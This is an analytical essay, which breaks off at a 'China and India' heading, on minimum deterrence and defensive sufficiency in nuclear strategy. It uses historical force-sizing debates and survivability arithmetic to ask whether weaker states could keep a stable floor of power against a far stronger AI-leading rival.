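# Minimum deterrence and defensive sufficiency as precedents for a stable floor of power

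## What is a floor of power, and why might one be enough?

Minimum deterrence and reasonable sufficiency are two military doctrines of the nuclear age. Under minimum deterrence, a state keeps only the nuclear weapons it needs to inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation for an attack. Reasonable sufficiency, which was Soviet policy from 1986 to 1991, held that the armed forces should be strong enough to repel an attack but too small, or wrongly built, to launch one. Both doctrines rest on what strategists call sufficiency, the claim that security depends on having enough for a defined task and doesn't require matching the rival.

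The claim also matters outside military planning. If one country or company gets far ahead in artificial intelligence, the others may never catch up. Their safety will then depend on whether they can have enough power to be safe without matching the leader.

### Rich and at someone's mercy

Suppose that AI makes every country richer, but one country ends up owning nearly all of the most capable systems. Much of the policy work on this situation is about sharing the wealth. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* covers efforts to widen access to what AI produces by sharing computing power, opening up AI systems or handing over part of the proceeds. These efforts could succeed and still leave the recipients exposed. A country that runs its hospitals on AI models hosted abroad has better hospitals, but its supplier can switch the models off. If the supplier then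 demands a naval base or a change of government, the better hospitals don't help the country refuse, and they give it more to lose. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* goes further and predicts that benefit sharing, on its present course, will reinforce the concentration of power. That forecast may be too pessimistic, but a country can become richer while becoming less able to refuse such demands.

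Such a country lacks a floor of power, a level of capacity at which a weaker party can stop a stronger one from imposing its will on vital matters, however large the gap between them. A floor doesn't depend on the size of the gap, so it differs from both parity (rough equality of forces between rivals) and a cap on the gap.

Let *s* be the stronger party's capacity, and let *F(s)* be the least capacity the weaker party needs to still be able to refuse.

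- Someone who insists on parity believes that *F(s)* is about equal to *s*.
- Someone who would settle for a cap (no rival more than five times as strong, say) believes that *F(s)* is some fraction of *s*. The weaker party may lag, but it has to keep growing as the leader grows.
- Someone who believes in a floor thinks that *F(s)* levels off. Past a certain point the leader can double its strength and double it again, and the weaker party needs nothing more.

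A floor is attractive because nobody has to restrain the leader. The danger is that we might be wrong about the shape of *F(s)*. If it keeps rising without limit, however slowly, any fixed amount of protection will eventually be too little, and the supposed floor will work only while the leader's power stays below some cap.

### The doubt: power looks positional

A ten-metre wall protects a town from a besieger with eight-metre ladders. If he builds twelve-metre ladders, the wall loses most of its value even though the wall itself hasn't changed.

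Philosophers call a good positional when its value to you depends on how much of it other people have. Political power is the standard example in Freiman's *Priority and Position* (2014), because doubling everyone's votes would leave the people with the fewest no more powerful than before. Freiman uses a test from the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, under which a good is positional only if increasing its supply cannot benefit those who have less of it unless their relative position also changes. If the power of states passes that test, making every state stronger in proportion does not help the weak ones, and a leading state that grows stronger while they do not makes them worse off without taking or damaging anything they own.

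The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *The Elements of Law* (1640) that opposed powers cancel, so that power is simply "the excess of the power of one above that of another". On that view a floor of power is close to a contradiction, since the weaker party has no excess and so, in Hobbes's sense, no power. But six chapters later Hobbes gives what looks like a counterexample. He holds that people in a state of nature should count as equals, because the weaker can destroy the stronger: "there needeth but little force to the taking away of a man's life". The force needed depends on how easily a human body breaks. A strong man's surplus strength doesn't make him much harder to kill in his sleep, so in this case *F(s)* does level off.

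Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, draws a distinction that helps to reconcile the two passages. He calls a good position-sensitive when rank affects its value only because of how things happen to be arranged. For example, having a better degree than other people is worth money because employers compare degrees when they hire, and they could hire differently. He calls a good position-defined when it consists in holding a rank, such as first place in a race. So whether power is positional depends on what its holder wants it for. A state that wants to be the strongest must outrank every other state. For a state that wants to avoid invasion, how much safety depends on rank is determined by weapons and geography, and a different weapon might make the state safe whatever its rank.

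### Two precedents

Some strategists thought the nuclear bomb was that weapon. At the end of the 1950s, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* attacked an increasingly popular theory called "minimum deterrence". According to this theory, it didn't matter if the Soviet Union got ahead of the United States in the arms race, so long as the Americans could still destroy Soviet cities. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the US Navy, argued for a version called finite deterrence in the early 1960s. Erästö (2022) recounts in *Revisiting ‘Minimal Nuclear Deterrence’* that the case for large arsenals won that argument, but the idea returned to American debate in the early 1990s and again around the New START arms treaty of 2010. She concludes that nuclear parity is "largely irrelevant for deterrence", which is a claim about a floor in the full sense.

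The Soviet leadership under Mikhail Gorbachev adopted reasonable sufficiency in 1986, and the doctrine ended with the Soviet state in 1991. It held that a great power could base the size of its forces on what they needed to repel an attack, rather than on the size of its opponents' forces. Unlike minimum deterrence, it also required forces to be visibly unfit for a large offensive, so that the other side would have less to fear and less reason to arm.

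The American critics of minimum deterrence had a serious objection. Air & Space Forces Magazine insisted that deterrent strength must be "dynamic, not static", because what deters is the force that would survive an attack, and a growing Soviet force would leave less and less of the American bomber fleet. This is correct as far as it goes. If every additional Soviet missile can destroy some American bombers, no fixed number of bombers is a floor. Whether the objection defeats minimum deterrence depends on whether the rival's additional weapons can destroy the ones needed for retaliation, and much of the vocabulary of nuclear strategy exists to discuss that question.

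### The vocabulary of deterrence

To deter someone is to dissuade them from acting by changing what they expect to happen. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described two ways of doing this in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. The adversary may conclude that its aims are too difficult or too uncertain to achieve, which strategists call deterrence by denial, or that the penalties would outweigh the gains, which they call deterrence by punishment. A minefield along a border is an example of denial. Britain's missile submarines can't stop an incoming warhead, but they deter by punishment because an attacker has to expect them to fire back.

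The town wall was a case of denial, which is why taller ladders defeated it. Punishment has a better claim to provide a floor. It depends on how much harm the attacker is willing to suffer, and an attacker who grows richer or better armed doesn't obviously become willing to lose more cities. (Unless, of course, the new wealth buys a way to stop the retaliation.)

Still, being able to hurt others doesn't make you safe, as Hobbes saw. His equals, each able to kill the others, live in mutual fear, and each has reason to subdue the rest before they become dangerous. NuclearPolicy101's *Deterrence* (2025) gives an example from the Second World War. The United States sent a fleet of B-17 bombers to Clark Air Base in the Philippines, hoping to deter Japan. The military parked them wing tip to wing tip, which kept the taxiways clear for a quick take-off. This also made them an easy and very attractive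 target, and Japan removed the threat by striking first.

Japan used ordinary bombs at Clark, but the attack followed the logic of a **first strike**, which is meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they can be used. A first strike targets weapons and command systems instead of cities and industry, a choice strategists call **counterforce**. The usual example is a missile aimed at another missile's silo. A **second strike** is nuclear retaliation after absorbing a first strike. In his 1961 budget message, which the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) quoted as one of the most authoritative statements of American policy, President Kennedy sought to make plain to any aggressor that enough of the American force would survive a first strike, and get through the attacker's defences, to inflict unacceptable loss. **Survivability** is the likelihood that enough of a force will survive a first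 strike to do that. It is high for a submarine hidden in the ocean and very low for a row of parked bombers.

The analyst Albert Wohlstetter treated the difference between striking first and striking second as central to deterrence. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, he complained that planners kept confusing deterrence with matching the enemy's ability to strike first, and wrote that "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it." This definition undermines the case for parity, because one obsolete bomb, dropped in time, might destroy many modern jets and missiles on the ground. A state could therefore match its rival weapon for weapon and deter nothing. The definition also undermines the simple version of minimum deterrence, in which a few bombs are automatically enough. Wohlstetter rejected that view because even many bombs might not be enough.

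So a nuclear floor, if there is one, has to be the number of weapons left after the worst attack the rival can make, not the number owned. Erästö accepts that some spare weapons are necessary, but argues that survivability depends mainly on the quality and arrangement of the force: whether the weapons are mobile, whether they are hidden, and how deep underground they are. If she is right, *F(s)* rises only a little when a rival builds more missiles, but a lot when it learns to find hidden submarines, even if it builds no more missiles.

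### Survival, independence and an equal say

The phrase "vital matters" in the definition of a floor covers more than one thing. A weaker party may want to survive. It may want independence in vital matters, so that nobody can force it to give up territory or replace its government. Or it may want an equal say in decisions the parties make together.

A state can survive and still lose its independence. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's summary of his views, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn warned that even when both sides believe the balance of terror is reliable, an aggressor can stage "an unlimited number of Munichs", a reference to the 1938 conference at which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia instead of fighting him. The worry is that if a state can threaten only mutual ruin, nobody will believe it would carry out the threat over one province, so an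 aggressor can take provinces one at a time. Kahn's remedy was a force able to fight a war, win it and recover, which amounts to denying that a floor is enough.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, speaking alongside Lalwani to 80,000 Hours, took a more hopeful view. He argued that nuclear weapons generally set an upper limit on coercion, because anyone who threatens a nuclear state's territory or the survival of its regime risks escalation. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far superior, yet there are real limits to what the United States can make Russia do. This is good evidence that nuclear weapons can offset a large economic gap, but not that a small arsenal would be enough, since Russia's is roughly as large as America's.

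Kahn and Winter-Levy disagree mainly about whether a threat to run some risk of nuclear war is believable when the stakes are smaller than survival. They may both be right, but about different disputes. Winter-Levy's limit applies where the weaker side cares intensely about the outcome. Kahn's Munichs are most plausible where the defender would rather lose a place or interest than risk a war over it, which is more likely to be true of an ally's province than of the defender's own capital.

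A floor cannot supply an equal say, which is a different kind of good. Cass classes civic status, the rank people hold as citizens, as a position-defined good, because being an equal consists in standing no lower than anyone else. A citizen with one vote doesn't have an equal say if her neighbours have a thousand each, and giving her ten would change nothing if they then got ten thousand. Cass adds that there seems to be reason to object to any inequality in votes, whereas with wealth and education the objection is to gaps that grow too large. An equal say therefore seems to need parity in some things and a cap on inequality in others.

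Both precedents were designed to protect a state's survival and independence. In its narrowest form, minimum deterrence aims only to stop others from using nuclear weapons, which protects survival. Some advocates would also use the nuclear threat to deter a conventional invasion, which protects independence too. Reasonable sufficiency was meant to repel attack, so it covered both. Neither doctrine was meant to give weaker states an equal part in running the world. A state with a secure deterrent may be able to refuse to hand over a province and still have almost no influence on the rules it trades under.

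## How can a small nuclear force deter a much larger one?

A state that keeps a small nuclear force is betting that a rival with ten times as many weapons gains almost nothing from the extra ones. The American strategist Bernard Brodie argued in 1946 that if 2,000 bombs are enough to destroy a country's economy, it hardly matters that one side has 2,000 and the other has 6,000.

1. A few nuclear weapons exploding on cities do more harm than a government could hope to make good by winning a war.
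2. Once the largest cities are gone, each further weapon adds less.
3. The rival's surplus lets it destroy the weaker side more thoroughly, but doesn't protect its own cities.
4. So the surplus is useful only if it can destroy the weaker side's weapons before launch, or stop them on the way.

In *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979), the political scientist Robert Jervis compared nuclear stockpiles with armies. A larger army could once both conquer a neighbour and keep that neighbour's soldiers out, but a larger nuclear stockpile doesn't keep out the other side's weapons. Jervis therefore called the ability to destroy the other side's cities "an absolute, not a relative, one", which means that *F(s)* levels off. He also thought this weakened the security dilemma, in which each state's precautions alarm its neighbours because an army big enough to defend a country is usually big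 enough to invade the one next door. Two states can both have a second strike, and neither then has to respond when the other builds more than it needs.

A small nuclear force can deter a much larger one partly because even the winner of an all-out nuclear war would be worse off for having fought it. Jervis, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), pointed out that Britain and France came out of the Second World War worse off than they went in, but better off than if they had let the Nazis win, so it made sense for them to fight. After an all-out nuclear war, both sides would wish they had made the concessions that could have avoided it.

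Brodie and Jervis were thinking of two superpowers. The French general Pierre Gallois applied their reasoning to medium-sized powers such as France. He argued that an attacker gains little by conquering a small country, so the country only has to threaten damage greater than that gain. In 1981 the American theorist Kenneth Waltz extended the reasoning to new nuclear states in general, arguing that a modest force would make their enemies cautious too.

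### What each further weapon adds

In the 1960s the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office tried to quantify the second step. Alain Enthoven, who ran the office, and his colleague K. Wayne Smith published the estimates in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the book gives the estimates for American retaliation with warheads equivalent to one megaton (a million tons of TNT) each.

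| Warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 15% (about 37 million people) | 59% |
| Second 100 | a further 6% | a further 13% |

The returns diminish because the first warheads are aimed at the biggest cities and later ones at smaller places. The curve starts even more steeply in a US Navy report of December 1957, published with other declassified papers in *How Much is Enough?* (Burr, 2009). The report estimated that ten delivered weapons would cause a quarter as many casualties as the first hundred, so each of the first ten would cause about three times as many as each of the next ninety. If the same ratio held for the Pentagon's later estimate, ten warheads would kill about nine million people, but this is only a rough guide because the two calculations assumed different weapons.

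The true death tolls could be much higher. Feiveson, Ullman and von Hippel (1985), in *Reducing U.S. and Soviet nuclear arsenals*, observed that the Pentagon's calculations seem to leave out radioactive fallout and the effects of economic collapse on survivors. They measured destructive power in "equivalent megatons", a unit based on the area a bomb flattens, which grows with only the two-thirds power of its yield. A 100-kiloton bomb has a tenth of the yield of a one-megaton bomb but flattens about a fifth of the area. They estimated that about 50 equivalent megatons, or roughly 250 bombs of that size, would destroy half the urban area of the Soviet Union by blast and fire.

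The second hundred warheads in the table would still kill about 15 million more people. For the argument to work, the rival's fear has to level off even as the damage grows, and we can't tell from a damage curve where that happens.

Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, chose a point on the curve using a criterion called assured destruction. American forces had to be able to absorb a Soviet first strike and then destroy 20 to 25% of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* adds that planners had to assume the war would start under the worst conditions they could reasonably imagine. By Enthoven and Smith's figures, 200 delivered warheads would meet the criterion.

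Enthoven and Smith called the criterion a judgement, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001) suggests it was more arbitrary than that. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had asked for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles, and McNamara kept asking his adviser William Kaufmann what the ceiling was. His staff made some arbitrary assumptions and produced one. Kaufmann later called assured destruction "a white lie" and said its main purpose was to fend off the Air Force. The percentages are therefore much better evidence about American budgets than about what Soviet leaders feared.

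McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, thought the whole exercise unreal. In a passage quoted by Feiveson and colleagues, he wrote that real political leaders would see in advance that losing one city to one hydrogen bomb was a catastrophic blunder. Losing ten cities would be worse than anything in history, and losing a hundred was "unthinkable". He called this effect existential deterrence, meaning that leaders hold back because catastrophe is possible at all, whatever the details of the arsenals and targeting plans. If he was right, a state needs to be able to deliver between one and a hundred weapons, and the number is closer to one. Bundy had watched two presidents at close range, including during the Cuban missile crisis, so his view of American leaders deserves a hearing, but he had not observed Soviet leaders in the same way.

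### How many have to survive

These figures are for weapons delivered, and a state has to own more than it expects to deliver. Admiral Burke estimated that destroying the Soviet Union would take 232 warheads. According to Brookings' *How Much Was Enough*, fewer than 15 submarines could have carried them, but planners wanted a larger fleet so that enough would survive a Soviet attack.

Suppose a state has *N* launchers (silos, trucks or submarines), each with one warhead, and an attack destroys each launcher with probability *p*, independently of the others. The expected number of survivors is *N*(1 − *p*), and the chance that none survives is *p*^*N*.

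| Launchers | Chance that each is destroyed | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 20 | 99% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 200 | 99% | 2 | 13% |

In the first row, the attacker destroys 18 of 20 launchers on average but still has an 88% chance of being hit by at least one warhead. If Bundy was right about leaders, no sane one would take that risk. In the second row, the attacker destroys 99% of the launchers on average instead of 90%, and it will probably not be hit at all. The improvement looks small if you count launchers destroyed, but it cuts the expected number of surviving launchers by a factor of ten, and the defender needs ten times as many launchers to get back to where it was. A small force can therefore look secure for years and then lose most of its value because the attacker got slightly better.

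(An average of two survivors isn't a promise of two, either. In the first row there is a 39% chance that fewer than two survive.)

The effect of the rival's surplus on *p* depends on whether the rival knows where to aim. Feiveson and colleagues assumed that two warheads aimed at each missile silo would destroy 80% of the silos. Suppose each further pair destroys 80% of those that remain, so that four warheads per silo destroy 96%. Then, on average, four of twenty silos would survive an attack with 40 warheads, but fewer than one would survive an attack with 80. To be sure of averaging four survivors again, the defender needs 32 silos. Real attacks would be messier, but the direction is clear. Because the rival knows where the silos are, *F(s)* keeps rising as it builds more warheads, so a fixed number of silos isn't a floor.

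For a submarine at sea, as Erästö argued, *p* depends on how well the rival can search and hardly at all on how many warheads it has. Feiveson and colleagues found something similar for a world in which each superpower had cut its arsenal to 2,000 warheads. About half of the attacked side's warheads would survive a first strike, and the result depended mainly on how many bombers were on alert and how many submarines were at sea, and much less on the number of attacking warheads. This lends Erästö some support, although it doesn't test a small force against a large one, since both sides had made the same cuts.

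Hiding brings a new problem, because the formula *p*^*N* assumes that each launcher's fate is independent of the others', while submarines all rely on the same way of hiding. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rival has secretly found a way to track every submarine. Then the chance of losing the whole fleet is at least 10%, whether it has 20 boats or 2,000. Adding a second kind of launcher reduces the risk of losing the entire force. If the state also has missiles on trucks, and the rival has a separate 10% chance of having found a way to track those, the chance that it can track both is 1%. How likely such a discovery is with modern sensors is a question for later.

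As insurance, McNamara's staff planned for each of the three American forces (bombers, land-based missiles and submarines) to carry enough warheads to deliver 400 megatons by itself. McNamara said in *Mutual Deterrence* that the weapons on alert alone numbered more than 2,200, and that 400 of them would be enough to destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. A small state can also build in redundancy, but it probably can't afford three separate forces.

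Even three forces all depend on orders from the same few people, so having different kinds of launchers doesn't help if one attack can cut off those orders to all of them. Feiveson and colleagues worried more about the vulnerability of nuclear command and control than about the vulnerability of the weapons. The designers of the American command system believed that, even after an ambitious upgrade, it could withstand at most a few hundred warheads before the government lost positive control of its arsenal.

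### Wohlstetter's objection

Albert Wohlstetter had been making this complaint since the 1950s. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, he and his RAND colleague Henry Rowen wrote a long critique of minimum deterrence for the US Air Force's planners (Wohlstetter and Rowen, 1959). They argued that having weapons left after an attack isn't enough. Somebody has to recognise the attack, somebody with authority has to be alive to decide on a response, the order has to reach launchers that still work, and the missiles or bombers have to get through the enemy's defences. If there are five such stages and each works four times out of five, the retaliation works about one time in three.

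Wohlstetter and Rowen called the Polaris missile submarine an extremely promising system, but they didn't think that putting the weapons to sea solved this problem. An enemy might track a submarine before it fired, or sink it after its first missile gave away its position, and the smaller the fleet, the more effort the enemy could concentrate on each boat. Nor could the whole government go to sea. They allowed that the countermeasures might be too expensive for the enemy, but said this would mean that the arms race favoured the United States, "not that there would be no race". This seems right to methodical supporters of a floor as well, since a floor lasts only while undermining it is too expensive for the rival.

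The five-stage problem creates uncertainty for the attacker too. If the defender's retaliation works one time in three, the attacker has a one-in-three chance of losing its cities, and it would need to be almost certain of avoiding that before a strike looked sensible. Jervis listed what the attacker would have to take on trust: nobody has tested the missiles under wartime conditions, nobody knows how hard the other side's silos are, and the accuracy figures come from test ranges in other parts of the world. A one-in-three chance of retaliation may therefore be enough to deter an attack, though it should still worry the defender.

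Wohlstetter and Rowen also thought that advocates of minimum deterrence settled for threatening too little damage. The usual standard was about ten million Soviet dead, a quarter of the people in the 135 largest cities. The Soviet Union had lost more than twice that many in the Second World War and recovered. If Soviet leaders in a crisis expected the United States to strike first and kill 150 million people, they might see ten million dead as the lesser evil and attack before the United States did. Wohlstetter and Rowen concluded that deterrence required threatening many times ten million deaths.

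That is a good objection to a superpower that keeps a first-strike force and relies on threatening to kill ten million people. It is weaker against minimum deterrence proper, because the 150 million deaths in the example come from an American first strike. A state whose force is too small to disarm its rival gives the rival much less reason to strike first. The Navy's analysts had made this point in 1957, writing that with invulnerable submarines there would be "no premium on striking the first blow".

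Their last argument was about what happens if deterrence fails through accident or miscalculation. They estimated that a war beginning in 1963 might kill 160 million Americans. Better protection for American forces, a modest counterforce capability and sheltered air defences might cut this to 60 million, and fallout shelters to about 30 million. Some readers might see no difference between two such disasters, but they replied that it was 100 million people. Supporters of minimum deterrence can't answer this argument, because a small force aimed at cities can't limit the damage at home.

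But they also conceded that counterforce and city defences could frighten an enemy into striking early. They judged the danger tolerable because an intelligent enemy could kill 40 or 50 million Americans even if the United States struck first. If a competent opponent can do that much damage after being struck first, the stronger side's heavy spending on counterforce hasn't made it free to attack.

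### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Even if the weapons survive and the orders get through, the stronger side may, as Kahn worried, seize a province or destroy some missile silos and leave the cities alone. If the weaker side then destroys the attacker's cities, it will lose its own about half an hour later, so the attacker has reason to doubt the threat.

Strategists call this the credibility problem. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described a version of it, the stability-instability paradox, in which each side becomes freer to start a smaller war as both become surer that nobody will start an all-out one. Many American officials favoured a remedy called flexible response, which meant having forces able to fight at every level of violence. That requires something like parity, so if flexible response is the only remedy, minimum deterrence fails.

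The economist Thomas Schelling offered another answer, which he called the threat that leaves something to chance. Two climbers are roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can step closer to the edge, where the ground is loose and both might fall. Similarly, a government can deter an attack by convincing others that a war, once begun, might get out of control, even if they doubt it would choose suicide.

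An aggressor has reason to hold back if *r* × *L* is greater than *G*, where *G* is what it stands to gain, *L* is what it would lose in a nuclear war, and *r* is the chance that its move leads to one. If losing its cities would be a thousand times worse than failing to get a province, a risk of just over one in a thousand is enough. The aggressor's surplus warheads don't change this calculation unless they can reduce *L* by disarming the defender.

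Jervis used the same idea against the scenario of the destroyed silos, asking what the attacker would have gained. Until the attacker has destroyed nearly all of the other side's weapons, that side can do about as much damage as it could on the first day. It might even hold its fire, keep the attacker's cities under threat and carry on bargaining as before. Relative numbers would matter only in a war in which both sides shoot at each other's weapons and spare the cities until one side runs out of weapons. Either side could end those limits by attacking cities, and Jervis thought that no leader could count on them holding, because even a strike on military targets would kill unprecedented numbers of civilians.

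Jervis's argument has a gap when the forces are very unequal. He assumed that both sides would be destroyed, so the outcome of a crisis would depend on which of them cared more, and he expected this to favour the side defending what it already has. But if one side has ten surviving warheads and the other has thousands, the stronger side stands to lose ten cities while the weaker side stands to lose everything, which gives the weaker side more reason to back down. To apply Jervis's argument to a very small force, you have to add Bundy's claim about ten cities or Gallois's claim about the size of the prize. Both are plausible when the weaker side's own territory is at stake, but much less so in a dispute over fishing rights. The record of past crises can help show whether weaker nuclear states have in fact given way more often.

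### Allies, and adversaries with other values

The most thorough recent critique of minimum deterrence came from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute. Payne's main objection in *Minimum Deterrence* (2013) was that nobody can know that a small fixed arsenal will deter every leader, because leaders see the world differently, take different risks and respond differently to pressure. Some rulers may care more about their own survival and their instruments of power than about their cities, and threatening bunkers and security forces may take more weapons, and different types, than threatening cities. The United States may also have to deter several opponents at once.

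Uncertainty about leaders counts against every estimate of how many warheads are enough, including the high ones. Nobody can know that 200 warheads will deter a strange enough ruler, but the same is true of 1,550, the limit on deployed warheads under the New START treaty and the lowest number that one American commander would endorse. Jervis's example was Japan, which went to war with the United States in 1941 despite American superiority. Japan's leaders knew they couldn't win an all-out war, but they believed that the alternative was to lose their national existence, and they wrongly expected the Americans to settle for a limited war.

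Payne's point about rulers who don't value their cities is harder to answer. The Pentagon's damage curve counts dead civilians and ruined factories, so it doesn't show what would deter a dictator who would accept both. A small force could instead target some of what he does value, but it may not be able to reach things he has buried deeply enough or spread widely enough. The floor would be higher for such a ruler, and it might rise as he buries more of what he values. A country with several enemies also needs more warheads, but the increase depends on how many enemies it has, not on the size of their arsenals.

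Payne doubted that a small arsenal could protect American allies against an opponent with much stronger conventional forces nearby, since the United States would have to threaten to use nuclear weapons first and would have few options for doing so. This objection matters because, as Feiveson and colleagues acknowledged, most of the American arsenal existed to deter attacks on allies and other interests abroad, and only secondarily to defend the United States itself.

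They replied that a large arsenal hadn't solved the problem either. Since the Soviet Union acquired a secure second strike in the early 1970s, protecting Europe had depended on whether Moscow thought Washington might risk its own cities, and they saw no reason for that to change if each side had 2,000 warheads. If they were right, the allies would lose little from cuts to the arsenal, but only because the promise to protect them was already doubtful. A state that wants to protect only itself has an easier task, because it doesn't need to persuade anyone that it would risk its capital for another country's. Most of Payne's list doesn't apply to it.

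## How small a force have nuclear states judged sufficient?

A government that decides not to match its rival still has to choose a number of weapons, and most have chosen it by working backwards from a task. Suppose that *D* warheads have to reach their targets, that a share *a* of the force will survive an attack and be ready to fire, and that a share *q* of what it fires will get through the rival's defences. The state then has to own about

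*N* = *D* / (*a* × *q*)

If 100 warheads must arrive and half the force survives, the state needs 200 when the rival has no defences and 400 when the rival's defences stop half of them. The size of the rival's stockpile doesn't appear in the formula, but the rival can lower the share of warheads that survive (*a*) by finding launchers and the share of those that get through (*q*) by building interceptors.

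| Case | Force | What it had to do | What moved the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admiral Burke, 1961 | 45 submarines, 720 missiles | Destroy a fixed list of Soviet targets | The Air Force wanted a much longer list |
| Britain, 1968–1996 | 4 submarines, 64 missiles | Destroy Moscow | The number held, but Soviet interceptors forced a costly redesign |
| President Carter's inquiry, 1977 | 200–250 missiles or bombers on each side | Retaliate | The Pentagon wanted to hit more targets and reassure allies |
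| US Air Force authors, 2010 | 311 weapons | Retaliate | Never adopted |
| France, 2008 | Under 300 warheads | Inflict unacceptable damage | Threats had receded since the Cold War |
| France, 2026 | More than about 290, total secret | Inflict damage no state could recover from | Rivals' defences and possible cooperation between them |
| China, about 2020 | 200–320 warheads (estimates) | Retaliate after a nuclear attack | Stable for decades |
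| China, 2025 | About 600 warheads (estimate) | Officially the same | Disputed |
| India, 2025 | About 180 warheads (estimate) | Inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation | Two nuclear rivals and new technology |

### Burke's list and the Air Force's list

Burke at first wanted about 40 Polaris submarines with 16 missiles each. By July 1961, two days before he retired, he was asking the Senate for 45. He expected about 400 of their 720 missiles to be on station at any time, with 15% under repair and the rest in reserve or travelling to and from patrol (Blanton and Burr, 2010, *Key Documents on Nuclear Weapons Policy, 1945-1990*). The Navy's list had 232 targets, so about four in ten of the missiles on station could fail and still leave one for each target.

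Burke aimed at the Soviet government's control centres and at industry, and building more missiles didn't add to either. His *D* was therefore fixed, which is why the Navy called the strategy finite. The Air Force aimed mainly at Soviet weapons, so its target list grew whenever the Soviet Union built more of them.

In 1960 President Eisenhower put the head of the Strategic Air Command in charge of the staff that wrote the nuclear war plan. Burke predicted a "tremendous" number of weapons. According to Burr, the first plan aimed more than 3,200 weapons at over a thousand targets.

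The politics of the time also favoured the Air Force. Many people in Washington believed that the Soviet Union was about to open a "missile gap", with enough long-range missiles to destroy American bombers on the ground. Senator John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap and won the presidency. Eisenhower worried about building too much, but he was unsure what the Soviets had, so he backed a large force of land-based Minuteman missiles as well as Polaris. Burke thought the forces already deployed would deter "even the maddest Russian". A missile gap was in fact a good argument for his submarines, because extra Soviet missiles couldn't threaten them.

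Robert McNamara might have supported minimum deterrence. In his first days as defence secretary, he was greatly impressed by a briefing on a Pentagon study that attacked counterforce, though the study also cast doubt on whether minimum deterrence was a credible enough threat. A few days later, a RAND briefing in favour of counterforce impressed him more. In September 1961 he advised Kennedy to reject minimum deterrence, because he wanted to be able to hit the forces that the Soviets might hold back for later attacks and doubted that a minimum deterrent would prevent aggression against American allies.

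McNamara still bought 41 Polaris submarines with 16 missiles each. This was almost exactly the fleet Burke had first proposed, but it was part of a much larger force that included 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

Both services had a stake in the outcome. A force made up mostly of submarines would have moved money and prestige from the Air Force to the Navy, and one of Burke's own admirals warned that a later version of the plan would look "parochial". The Air Force had the same kind of interest in a long target list.

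### Later attempts in Washington

McNamara changed his mind, and in 1986 he wrote that five hundred or fewer warheads were enough. In 1977, a few days after taking office, President Jimmy Carter had asked his defence secretary, Harold Brown, what would happen if each superpower cut down to 200–250 missiles or bombers. The United States then had 2,092 and the Soviet Union 2,462.

Brown doubted that so few launchers could meet the assured-destruction standard or cover many military targets. He also thought European allies would stop believing that American nuclear weapons protected them, and that China and others could catch up with the superpowers. His most interesting objection was that cheating could matter more at low numbers. A hundred hidden launchers hardly matter if each side has 2,000, but they might matter a great deal if each has 200.

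This objection is weaker against submarines, which Carter preferred. If the 200 launchers were silos or parked bombers, Brown would be right, and the agreed number would be safe only as long as both sides kept to it. Carter later told the Soviet ambassador that he was interested in "several hundred" missiles, but in Moscow that March his government proposed 1,800 to 2,000 launchers. The Soviets rejected even that, because they would have had to make the larger cuts.

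In 2010 a US Air Force journal published a proposal for an arsenal of 311 nuclear weapons, with 192 on submarines, 100 on land-based missiles and 19 on bombers. James Forsyth and Gary Schaub, who taught at the Air Force's university, wrote it with Chance Saltzman, an Air Force colonel who later led the US Space Force. Their reasoning was close to that of Jervis and Waltz.

That spring, the United States and Russia signed New START, whose limit of 1,550 deployed warheads was about five times as high. Blanton and Burr describe the treaty's levels as very close to Burke's. This is true of launchers, since the treaty allowed 700 deployed missiles and bombers and Burke wanted 720 missiles. But Burke's missiles carried one warhead each, so the treaty allowed more than twice as many warheads as he wanted.

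### Britain and the defences of Moscow

Britain built four Polaris submarines, with 64 missiles between them, and could count on keeping only one at sea. British planners judged that this force would deter the Soviet leadership if it could destroy Moscow without American help, a standard that became known as the Moscow criterion.

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began to build interceptor missiles around Moscow. The interceptors carried nuclear warheads, and each British missile released three warheads that fell fairly close together, so one interceptor might destroy more than one British warhead. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and its 1974 protocol restricted the Soviets to 100 interceptors at a single site, which limited the problem but didn't remove it.

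Britain responded with an upgrade called Chevaline. Engineers took one of the three warheads off each missile, hardened the other two against nearby explosions, and used the space for decoys. The work cost about £1 billion, and successive governments kept it secret from Parliament until 1980. Britain made these changes to maintain the same threat, so the one-third drop in warheads per missile doesn't show that it needed fewer of them.

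Britain could also have changed the target. In 1978 an official study of what should replace Polaris considered several options, one of which was to spare Moscow and destroy Leningrad and about nine other cities that the interceptors didn't protect. If Britain had chosen this option, Moscow's defences would hardly have mattered. But the people Britain hoped to deter worked in Moscow, and if Payne is right that some rulers value their instruments of power more than their cities, the capital was the most important target.

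Britain has publicly changed its view of how many warheads it needs. In 2010 it planned to cut its stockpile to 180, but in 2021 it raised the ceiling to 260 and stopped publishing how many were operational. Ben Wallace, the defence secretary, cited Russian investment in missile defence as a reason for the increase.

### China and India

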